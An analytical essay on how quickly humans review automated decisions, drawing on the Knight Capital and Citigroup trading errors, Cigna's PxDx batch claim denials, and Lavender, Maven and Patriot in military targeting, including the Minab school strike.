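Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its failure on 1 August 2012 began with a mistake in installing software. Knight used a program called a router to split each customer's order into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The router still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded so that it would stop once it had filled the order. In 2005, Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

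In July 2012, Knight wrote code for a new service and reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician was supposed to copy the new code to eight servers but missed one, and Knight had no procedure for a second person to check. On the missed server, the setting still activated Power Peg, which could no longer tell when an order was complete.

Starting at 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened, one of Knight's internal systems sent staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them, so nobody acted on them.

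When trading opened at 9:30, the eighth server started sending orders nonstop. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 a second. By the time Knight stopped it, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold another $3.15 billion that it didn't own. It eventually lost more than $460 million, about $10 million for each minute the router ran.

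Knight's senior staff saw a large position building as soon as the market opened. But their monitoring tool didn't display the firm's limits or raise automatic alerts, fell behind when volumes were high, and couldn't stop orders. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained trades collected, but hadn't connected it to the software that sent orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of nearly $2.5 million a second, so a connected limit might have stopped the router almost immediately.

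Knight's technology staff tried to diagnose the problem while the router was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which set off Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC faulted Knight for giving its staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

Staff could stop the router without understanding the fault, as long as they knew they were allowed to. The router handled about 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, so disconnecting it would also have interrupted legitimate business, and someone unsure of the cause may reasonably hesitate. An organisation can shorten the hesitation by deciding beforehand what size of loss or unexplained position justifies a shutdown, so that staff don't have to diagnose the fault before using the kill switch.

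A slower, more careful human step earlier could have prevented the incident. The SEC pointed out that a simple second check of the installation could have caught the missed server. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

### Citigroup: 711 warnings and one click

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for the dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the software created an order to sell 349 stocks worth a total of $444 billion.

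The trader checked the order but looked at a field that was wrong. That field normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the sale the trader had intended. Other fields on the screen showed the true value.

At 8:56, a pop-up listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, reports in its *Final Notice* (2024) that 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft warnings together, and overrode them without scrolling through the list. The trader then clicked "OK" on a second pop-up, which asked for final confirmation and showed a remaining value of about $196 billion.

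The orders began reaching the trading system at 8:56:40, so the trader dealt with both pop-ups in at most 40 seconds. Reading all 711 warnings at three seconds each would have taken over half an hour. The warning about the order's total value would have been the most useful, but it was at the bottom of the list, and because of the missing data it showed only that the system couldn't find the total.

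Automatic controls then stopped most of what the trader had approved or hadn't been able to approve, as the FCA sets out:

| What happened to the order | Number of stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created it by mistake | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks cancelled part of it before the final confirmation | 58 | $248bn |
| The trading system refused another part | 7 | $7bn |
| The trading system suspended a third part after selling had begun | 242 | $163bn |
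| The last part stayed active until the trader cancelled it | 42 | $24.6bn |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the cancellation. That was 0.3% of the mistaken order, but about 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The sales would probably have been much larger if the trading program had worked at full speed. The trader had chosen a program that spreads an order over the day in line with normal trading volumes. This gave the trader time to notice, at 9:07, that a risk screen showed a large and growing negative figure instead of a positive one. Cancelling the order took several attempts, and selling stopped at 9:10:30, almost 14 minutes after it began.

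The people responsible for monitoring didn't catch the error first. The staff of the usual desk were on leave, and those covering for them didn't pass on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The covering staff were phoning colleagues and checking news services to find out why the market had fallen, without realising that their own firm was involved. A second team's software had filtered out most of the relevant alerts. That team emailed about the incident 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

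In 2024, the FCA fined the Citigroup subsidiary £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million. Both regulators concluded that a hard block on the total value of an order would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion. The London desk had only a soft block at $100 million.

Knight's staff never approved the faulty orders, and they were too slow to understand and stop a machine that was already trading. Faster diagnosis or a better kill procedure would have reduced Knight's loss. At Citigroup, a person approved the order twice within 40 seconds, before any of it reached the market, so those measures would have helped only after the approval step had failed.

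A shorter list of warnings might have helped, and the FCA says well-designed pop-ups encourage traders to pause and review an order. But the final confirmation was short, and the trader still approved a figure more than 3,000 times the intended one. The trader had just seen what looked like the right number and may have stopped looking for mistakes. A hard block would have stopped the order whether or not the trader noticed the mistake.

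Even hard limits need people to maintain them, and they offer little protection if the people they constrain can raise them at will. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved by 5%. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, the bank raised that threshold to 15%, and nobody reviewed the change until after the incident. The Prudential Regulation Authority also found that, between January 2020 and February 2021, derivatives traders changed a maximum-value setting in another system 985 times without the required approval.

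### What trading gained in speed

Removing the approval of individual orders removes almost all the human delay from each order. Knight's router made 4 million trades in 45 minutes. A person who approved one trade a second without sleeping would need 46 days to get through them. Those trades were mistakes, but they give an idea of how much faster trading software can be than any human reviewer.

People still choose the limits, test the software and approve its installation, but they do this once for a very large number of orders. An hour spent checking a limit that then applies to 4 million orders comes to about a thousandth of a second per order. People therefore have time for careful review, which they wouldn't have if they had to examine every order. But one bad setting also affects every order that follows, as the fund company's choice to ignore price did in the Flash Crash.

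Once people no longer hold up each order, trading speed is limited by how much the market can absorb. The fund company sold its 75,000 contracts at least 15 times faster than in its earlier sale, but buyers couldn't keep up and the price collapsed. Citigroup's trading program worked slowly on purpose to avoid this. For a large sale, much of the remaining delay is useful because removing it leads to a worse price.

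Some of the gain also comes at other traders' expense. Kirilenko and colleagues argue that the fastest firms profit by taking the last contracts at a given price just before slower traders can. This speeds up the fast firms' trades without improving the market as a whole. The researchers couldn't measure the cost to slower traders directly because the CFTC had cut off academic access to the data.

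### Why these safeguards may not work elsewhere

Trading has unusually good ways of limiting and repairing mistakes. After the Flash Crash, the exchanges and the industry's own regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from earlier levels. A firm can often reverse a smaller mistake by buying back what it sold and paying the difference. This can be very expensive, as it was for Knight, but the damage is mostly financial and much of it falls on the firm that made the error. Money can't fully repair a wrongful arrest or a missed cancer, and the person harmed usually had no part in the decision.

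Even in trading, the possibility of reversing a decision later can make people less willing to act on it. During the Flash Crash, some firms held back partly because they feared that exchanges would cancel one of a pair of trades and leave them exposed on the other.

Exchange-wide halts depend on every order passing through the exchange, which can pause all trading in a contract at once. A five-second pause harms few people. Other decisions often lack such a central point. When one hospital stops using a faulty diagnostic program, other hospitals can keep using it, and the first hospital's patients still need a diagnosis.

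Numerical limits may be the hardest safeguard to copy in other fields. Software can compare an order's price and size with fixed thresholds, and in all three incidents those numbers were far outside the normal range. Developers of AI coding tools have also begun replacing some permission prompts with automatic checks, but a harmful command can be as short and ordinary-looking as a harmless one. Similarly, a wrongly refused loan may be for the same amount as a correctly refused one. A cap on refusals per hour would stop a lending program that suddenly rejected everyone, but it wouldn't detect one that rejected the wrong 10% of applicants every day.

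## Insurance denials signed in 1.2 seconds

Numerical limits like those in trading can't identify a wrongly refused health insurance claim. Many American states instead require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), the news organisation ProPublica and its partner The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, refused claims in batches without opening the patients' files. The report drew on internal records and interviews with former staff.

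### How PxDx works

The system is called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", and it works on bills for treatment that patients have already had.

1. Cigna keeps a list that pairs certain tests and treatments with the diagnoses that justify them. According to Cigna Healthcare, it covers about 50 low-cost services. More than 200 diagnosis codes justify a vitamin D test, for example.
2. After treating a patient, a doctor sends Cigna a bill with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis.
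3. Software looks up the two codes. If the list pairs them, Cigna pays automatically.
4. If the list doesn't pair them, the software marks the claim for denial and sends it to a *medical director*, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims.
5. The medical director signs a batch of denials electronically, and each patient receives a letter refusing payment.

The software recommends a denial, so a doctor who approves the recommendation refuses the claim.

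PxDx is a set of fixed rules, not a modern AI model, and the same pair of codes always gives the same result. Cigna (2025) denied in its formal answer to a lawsuit that PxDx is even an "algorithm", although a matching rule is one in the ordinary sense.

Before PxDx, a nurse screened a doubtful claim and a medical director reviewed it. Former executives told ProPublica that this could cost a few hundred dollars per denial. Alan Muney, the Cigna executive whose team built PxDx, said paying small claims had been cheaper than reviewing them.

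Batch signing changed which claims Cigna refused, as well as how quickly it refused them. In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without looking at the file. It added the test to the PxDx list after estimating that this would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. The estimated savings were roughly $135 per denial, less than an ordinary review could cost.

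### One hundred hours or 20,000

Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims through PxDx over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to records ProPublica reviewed. At that rate, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, compared with 20,000 hours at four minutes each.

In early 2022, Cigna's internal tables listed four minutes for a different task, deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance. That was never a target for PxDx, but it gives an idea of how long individual review would take. Spending 20,000 hours on review over two months would have required about 60 doctors working full time on nothing else, and Cigna circulated the tables to just over 70 doctors.

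The 1.2 seconds is an average for denials signed in batches, so it doesn't describe a doctor reading one case after another. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing 50 denials took ten seconds, or 0.2 seconds each. At the reported average, a batch of 50 would take a minute. The table applies these rates to all 300,000 denials and to the 121,000 that one medical director signed in January and February 2022.

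| Time per denial | 300,000 denials | One doctor's 121,000 denials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds (50 in ten seconds) | 17 hours | 7 hours |
| 1.2 seconds (reported average) | 100 hours | 40 hours |
| 4 minutes (for comparison) | 20,000 hours | 8,067 hours |

Two other medical directors signed more than 80,000 and 63,000 denials in the same two months. If the overall total also covers those months, the three directors signed most of the denials.

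Signing denials this quickly saved Cigna a great deal of labour but probably didn't shorten patients' waits by much. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a vitamin D test in the autumn of 2021 and received Cigna's denial early the next year. With enough doctors, Cigna could have spent four minutes reading his claim without noticeably lengthening that wait.

### What the doctors were supposed to do

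State regulators told ProPublica they expect medical directors to examine the patient's records, check the insurer's coverage policy and apply their own expertise. California's rules call for a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of each claim. Maryland's insurance regulator wrote that a director who rubber-stamped the software's output would struggle to comply with state law, which requires an objective, flexible evaluation of each case.

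Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides summarised their positions. It said its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. Former employees told ProPublica that the directors saw no patient records, and Muney said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

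Even by Cigna's account, the doctor had little more information than the software. A doctor who checks only the codes and the policy might catch a matching error, but would need the patient's file to discover that the codes leave out something important about the patient.

Cigna's better argument is that doctors had already exercised medical judgement when they wrote the coverage policies, which it says rest on peer-reviewed research. Trading firms do something similar when they set a limit once and apply it to millions of orders. But judging in advance works only if the codes capture everything that matters. The state rules also call for a doctor's judgement on each claim.

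The company also defends PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster. Cigna Healthcare (2023) said that the review happens after treatment, so it doesn't stop anyone from getting care, and that doctors in Cigna's network shouldn't bill patients for a refused service. A spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* said that PxDx gives medical directors time for more complex reviews.

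According to Cigna, the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all the company's claims. If the 300,000 denials are the other 6%, the software paid about 4.7 million claims in the same two months. Those payments could be very quick, but they would be just as quick if a doctor spent an hour on each mismatch.

### How managers set the pace

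The PxDx records don't show why the doctors worked so quickly. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients' Cases Too Quickly* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes how managers set the pace elsewhere in the company. Its main source, Debby Day, was a medical director at Cigna for more than 15 years. She reviewed cases that nurses had flagged for denial or were unsure about, including requests for *prior authorisation*, the insurer's agreement, before treatment, to pay for it.

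Cigna's monthly table of its doctors' output listed a "handle time" for each type of case. In early 2022 this was four minutes for a prior authorisation, two to five minutes for most drug requests and four and a half minutes for a decision on hospital discharge. Cigna says these were the average times its doctors took, but Day and others described them as maximums.

The table also gave each doctor a score. Cigna wouldn't explain how it calculated the score, but Rucker and Armstrong found a formula that exactly reproduced it for 87% of the doctors:

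score = (number of cases × handle time) / time worked

A doctor who spends the whole day on prior authorisations scores 100% if each takes four minutes and 50% if each takes eight. In October 2020, Cigna told Day to raise her score to at least 70% or risk losing her job. By this formula, she had to average no more than about 5.7 minutes on cases with a four-minute handle time.

A wrong decision raises the score as much as a right one, and finding mistakes takes time. Day said she found, for instance, that a nurse had recommended denying an ultrasound after recording the wrong body part. She and others asked how often appeals overturned the medical directors' decisions, but she said nobody would tell them.

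Cigna calls Day a disgruntled former employee. It says it used the table mainly to plan staffing, doesn't allow rubber-stamping, and doesn't tie pay to case-handling times or denials. It also argues that hurried doctors would have no reason to favour denials, because approving a request is quicker. Another former medical director disagreed because the nurses supplied ready-made wording for denials.

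Besides Day's own account, Rucker and Armstrong had the tables, a recorded call and emails, including one in which her manager listed case volume among the factors that determined raises and bonuses. This is good evidence that managers pressed at least one careful doctor to speed up. It doesn't show that the same targets produced the PxDx figures, which came from a separate process with a batch-signing tool.

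### The Kisting-Leung lawsuit

Patients sued Cigna over PxDx in federal court in California in July 2023. In their *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), six plaintiffs alleged that PxDx had denied their claims without a genuine review by a doctor. They took the 1.2-second figure from ProPublica, so the complaint doesn't independently confirm it.

The latest substantive ruling, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), decided which legal claims could continue. At this stage, a judge mostly assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. The court has therefore not found that Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each insurance claim, or that Cigna broke the law.

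The court did make one finding from evidence, in Cigna's favour, that three of the six plaintiffs had received their denials by other routes. A Cigna doctor had stated this in an affidavit, and the plaintiffs produced nothing to contradict it. The three included Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named. The court also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. It allowed them to amend those claims, but they chose not to.

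Two claims survived. Three plaintiffs could argue that Cigna had breached its duty to follow the plans' terms, and two of them could also sue under California's unfair competition law. The plaintiffs say their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. Cigna replied that medical directors did decide, because they signed the denials. Judge Dale Drozd held that this promise doesn't allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that, on the facts alleged, doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request couldn't even oversee the algorithm.

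The case has yet to resolve the factual question of whether Cigna's doctors did more than push the button. By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the two sides asked the judge to give the plaintiffs until 29 October 2026 to request class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. An earlier order scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027. Other patients are suing Cigna in Connecticut over PxDx.

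### California's SB 1120

California already allowed only a licensed doctor, or another health professional competent in the clinical issues, to refuse care as medically unnecessary. A California Assembly analysis lists this rule as existing law, and the surviving unfair competition claim against Cigna relies on it. The California Legislature's *SB 1120* (2024), which the governor approved that September, added restrictions on software. The California Department of Insurance's guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), explains that a software tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The law applies to reviews after treatment as well as before it.

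The law also limits how long insurers can take to decide. West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance claims* (2025) reports deadlines of five business days for standard requests, 72 hours for urgent ones and 30 days for reviews after treatment. These are maximums, so a doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds would meet all of them. The requirement that a doctor make the decision is supposed to prevent this, but whether it does depends on how courts and regulators judge whether a review was meaningful.

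### What appeals can show

Appeals might seem to offer a simple test of these denials, since a careless reviewer should lose many of them. But patients appeal only a small and unrepresentative share of denials. In one internal document, Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. The true error rate is:

error rate = a × r + (1 − a) × u

Here, a is the share of denials that patients appeal, r is the share of those appeals that succeed, and u is the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. Suppose a is 5% and, for illustration, 60% of appeals succeed. If the appeal reviewers are always right, at least 3% of all denials were wrong. Because the other 95% of denials are never appealed, we can infer very little from the 60% success rate about the share of all denials that were wrong, which could be anywhere from 3% to 98%.

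People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate. But many people with good cases pay a small bill to avoid the trouble, and patients who owe nothing because their doctor is in Cigna's network have little reason to appeal. Doctors can also resubmit a refused claim with a corrected code, and appeal counts would miss the resulting payments. An appeal may also succeed because of new information that the first reviewer didn't have.

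An unsuccessful appeal doesn't prove that the denial was right, either. Van Terheyden's test confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no previous deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test, and Cigna paid the $350 bill.

ProPublica gives no reversal rate for PxDx, and figures from other insurers can't substitute for one because they cover different treatments, patients and procedures. The plaintiffs state in their complaint that roughly 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but that figure also comes from outside PxDx, from a study of plans sold on the public insurance marketplaces.

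Appeals are also a form of rework, though probably not enough to cancel Cigna's savings. Batch signing saved its doctors about 19,900 hours over the two months, compared with spending four minutes on each claim. If 5% of the 300,000 patients appealed, Cigna's doctors would have had to spend about 80 minutes on each of the 15,000 appeals to use up those hours. Patients and their own doctors also spend time on appeals, but that doesn't reduce Cigna's savings.

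A random audit would measure the error rate much better than appeals do. Independent doctors could review the files for 1,000 randomly chosen denials, whether or not the patients had appealed, and estimate the share of wrong denials to within about three percentage points. At four minutes a file, the audit would take 67 hours, less than the 100 hours that Cigna's doctors reportedly spent signing denials.

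## Military targeting with Lavender and Maven

Cigna could pay a wrongly refused bill seven months late, but no appeal can reverse an air strike. Armed forces therefore put several steps between the data and the attack. The names vary, but the order is usually something like this:

1. *Nomination*: someone proposes a person, building or vehicle as a possible target.
2. *Identification*: analysts check that the target is what the nomination claims and that the law allows an attack on it.
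3. *Legal and collateral review*: lawyers and other specialists assess the expected harm to civilians and whether it would be excessive compared with the military gain.
4. *Approval*: a commander decides whether to strike.
5. *Attack*: staff assign a weapon and a crew carries out the strike.

Israel's Lavender and the American Maven Smart System both speed up parts of this sequence. Officially, both have a human in the loop, since neither can order a strike by itself.

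### Lavender in Gaza

In 2021, the commander of the Israeli intelligence unit 8200 published a book under a pen name, calling for a machine that could generate thousands of potential targets during a war. He wanted it to remove a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the magazines +972 and Local Call, reported that the army had used such a machine in Gaza.

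The report relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that began in October 2023. They said Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants and marked up to 37,000 of them as suspects. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found Lavender was right about 90% of the time. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

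One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target and handling dozens a day. The main check was that the target was male, because the armed groups' fighters are men. At that rate, one person could review all 37,000 names in 206 hours, compared with about 18 years of full-time work at an hour per name.

Checking that the target was male could catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a man who shared a militant's name or had acquired a militant's old phone. For those errors the check was a rubber stamp, and spending five minutes on it wouldn't have helped. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake. This figure doesn't measure civilian deaths, because the army didn't attack everyone on the list and its strikes also killed people who weren't on it.

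The officers said that software had shortened the collateral review too. It estimated how many people were in a house by reducing the usual number of residents by the share of the neighbourhood's population thought to have fled. A house with ten residents in a half-empty district counted as holding five, regardless of how many people were actually inside. Another program alerted staff when a man marked as a target entered his home.

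The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024; updated October 2026) describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence. It says that an analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification, and an operational commander must decide whether to strike. It also says that a person's presence in the database is not sufficient grounds for an attack, and that each strike needs its own assessment of civilian harm. In a statement to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one.

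Parts of the two accounts could both be true, because the IDF mostly describes its rules and the officers describe what they did. But the accounts contradict each other on whether Lavender predicted who was a militant. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares them and asks whether other staff vetted the targets after the officers' 20-second check. If a second team spent an hour on each name, 20 seconds would be a poor measure of the total scrutiny.

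Fortune (2024) could not verify the officers' accounts. Settling the dispute would require Lavender's logs, including the time spent on each name, the override rate and the later checks. The IDF's published description includes none of these figures.

### What Maven did in Iran

The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, combines military intelligence on one map and helps staff plan strikes. The United States used it in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, describes the process. AI models search video and satellite images and draw a yellow box around each possible target. A user selects a target, and the program ranks the available weapons by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the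 strike and watch the result.

Staff previously needed eight or nine systems for this and moved information between them by hand. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes.

Much of that time had little to do with judgement. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. By Amdahl's law, software that collected the data instantly could make the work 33 times faster without shortening the analysis. This is a good reason to doubt that faster targeting must be less careful.

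But the gain can't grow much beyond that without cutting into the analysis. An anonymous official cited by CSIS credited computer vision with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold increase. If those gains multiply, targeting became 50 times faster, and analysts have less time to think than before. These are loose figures from different people, so they don't show that checking suffered.

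CSIS also reports that in military exercises in 2023–24, a cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. That is roughly a hundredfold gain in output per person, but the comparison doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target.

Analysts remain responsible for confirming the AI's labels, and they have had good reason to check them carefully. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The models have probably improved since, but an analyst who confirms the yellow box without checking the image does not make the identification more accurate.

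Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, has said they used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets. According to Particle News, he insisted that humans gave the approval, but he did not say how long they took.

| Step | Lavender, by the officers' account | Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination | Software scored people and listed suspects | Software flags possible targets |
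| Identification | About 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the target was male | Analysts confirm the software's labels on one screen |
| Legal and collateral review | Software estimated how many people were in a house | No published times |
| Approval | Commanders' time unknown | A person approves; no published times |
| Attack | Other software reported when the target was at home | Software ranks the weapons and passes on the order |

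### One target every 86 seconds

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That is ten times what CSIS says was possible before Maven.

That figure is the average interval between targets, not the time anyone spent deciding on one. If N teams each work for h hours on a total of K targets, the average working time per target is:

time per target = N × h / K

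One team working through 1,000 targets in 24 hours has 86 seconds for each, and 20 teams sharing the work have 29 minutes for each. If those 20 teams had prepared the targets in advance, working ten hours a day for four weeks, they would have had 5.6 hours for each. The number of teams and their hours are illustrative, but they show that a count of 1,000 targets is consistent with either a careful or a careless process.

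Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that American officials had been developing targets in Iran for several years and reportedly added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack. Years of preparation don't guarantee that the targets were checked recently, and the added locations gave reviewers more to check.

The pace later slowed to 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks, or one every three to five minutes, according to a CSIS estimate reported by Al-Monitor (2026). Breaking Defense quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, as giving a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days. By the time the pace slowed, the military had presumably used up many of its prepared targets and had to find and check new ones during the fighting, so the slower pace doesn't mean that reviewers became more careful.

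If one commander had to approve every target personally during that first day, the strike count implies an average of no more than 86 seconds per decision, even without sleep. Calculating the real figure would require knowing how many people could approve strikes and how many approvals came before the war. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on how Maven had performed. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* reports experts' concern that human oversight is becoming a rubber stamp, which is possible but can't be established from the strike count.

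### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children. Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that in September the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that American forces carried out the strike, and concluded that it was a war crime.

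The United States had intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, but the mission found that the US hadn't sufficiently verified this or confirmed that the building was still a military objective. The mission considered this reckless, not just negligent. It reached a similar conclusion about a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd, which killed and wounded 22 civilians. The mission is an investigative body, and its findings are not a court's verdict. President Trump has said that nobody attacked the school intentionally.

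The Pentagon had not published its own inquiry by late October. The most detailed account of Maven's role comes from a Bloomberg investigation summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg's sources, who were involved in the internal review, said military records still labelled the school a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for the first day. The sources said some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Civilian-harm specialists, whose team had lost staff, didn't assess the site.

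An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators identified two main failures: staff missed the analyst's note, and the military's systems didn't exchange information. Satellite images also showed new walls and a separate entrance. But according to Semafor, a reviewer with outdated information who didn't compare new images with old ones would have had little reason to doubt the target.

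People failed to correct the record, and the software carried it into a list that people trusted. Semafor's sources blame people and not AI, but both contributed. Lawfare warns that AI lets bad data like this cause harm faster and on a larger scale.

Ten more minutes at the approval screen might not have saved the school, because an approver who saw only the outdated label, like Cigna's doctors with their billing codes, had little basis for rejecting the recommendation. Someone needed to find the note or compare the images. If comparing images takes 30 minutes per building, fifty analysts could check 1,000 buildings in ten hours each. Buildings don't move, so the analysts could finish before the war without delaying any strike.

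It is much harder to establish whether Maven increases or reduces civilian harm overall. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia, where American forces introduced it in December 2017. Civilian harm rose afterward, but the number of strikes that used Maven is classified, so the rise can't be attributed to the software.

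Shabibi also describes a 2019 American raid in Syria in which Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor said he and his two friends, who both died, were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of harm.

### The Patriot crew that had one minute

Some targeting decisions leave no time for any of these checks. On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams.

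The British Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings in 2004. Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar) heading straight for the battery. The crew checked for the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft and received none, probably because of a fault on the jet. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

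The board found that the computer's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, because they covered weapons from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to use. The crew's training had focused on general threats, not on spotting false alarms. The battery's own communications equipment hadn't arrived, which left the crew with a poorer picture of the surrounding airspace.

A 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's performance in the war more broadly. It found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army trained crews to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack, but coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. With so many friendly aircraft flying, even a low misclassification rate could endanger many of them. The report called for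 more operator involvement and changes to the software, displays and training.

The British board also concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited to fire, because the jet's flight path was changing. A delay can therefore prevent a mistake even if nobody uses the time to think. But if the jet had really been a missile, waiting could have killed the crew. The planners of the Minab strike faced no such threat from the building they were checking.

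### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a human in the loop for every attack, and it sets no minimum time for a decision, such as the five seconds in one proposed rule.

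The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The 2023 version requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks.

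Both kinds of weapon need rigorous testing under realistic conditions, trained operators, and controls that those operators can easily understand. The people who use these weapons must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war.

These rules largely fail to address hasty approval because they mainly regulate what a weapon can do by itself, and far less how well someone must examine the recommendation behind its target. Maven recommends targets but isn't itself a weapon, and a missile that a person sends to a chosen building doesn't become autonomous because the person chose the building in two seconds. Rubber-stamping might breach the duty of care, but it wouldn't trigger the senior review.

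### When speed is worth the risk

The military case for speed is strongest when the target can move or shoot back. A mobile missile launcher may fire and leave before a long review ends, and its missile may kill people whom a faster strike would have protected. A speaker at a Palantir event, quoted by Al-Monitor, argued that cutting the process from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete.

Software also lets analysts use information they would otherwise never see. The satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. A slow process isn't necessarily safer if it ignores most of the evidence. The IDF similarly argues that its own tools make analysis more precise and errors less likely.

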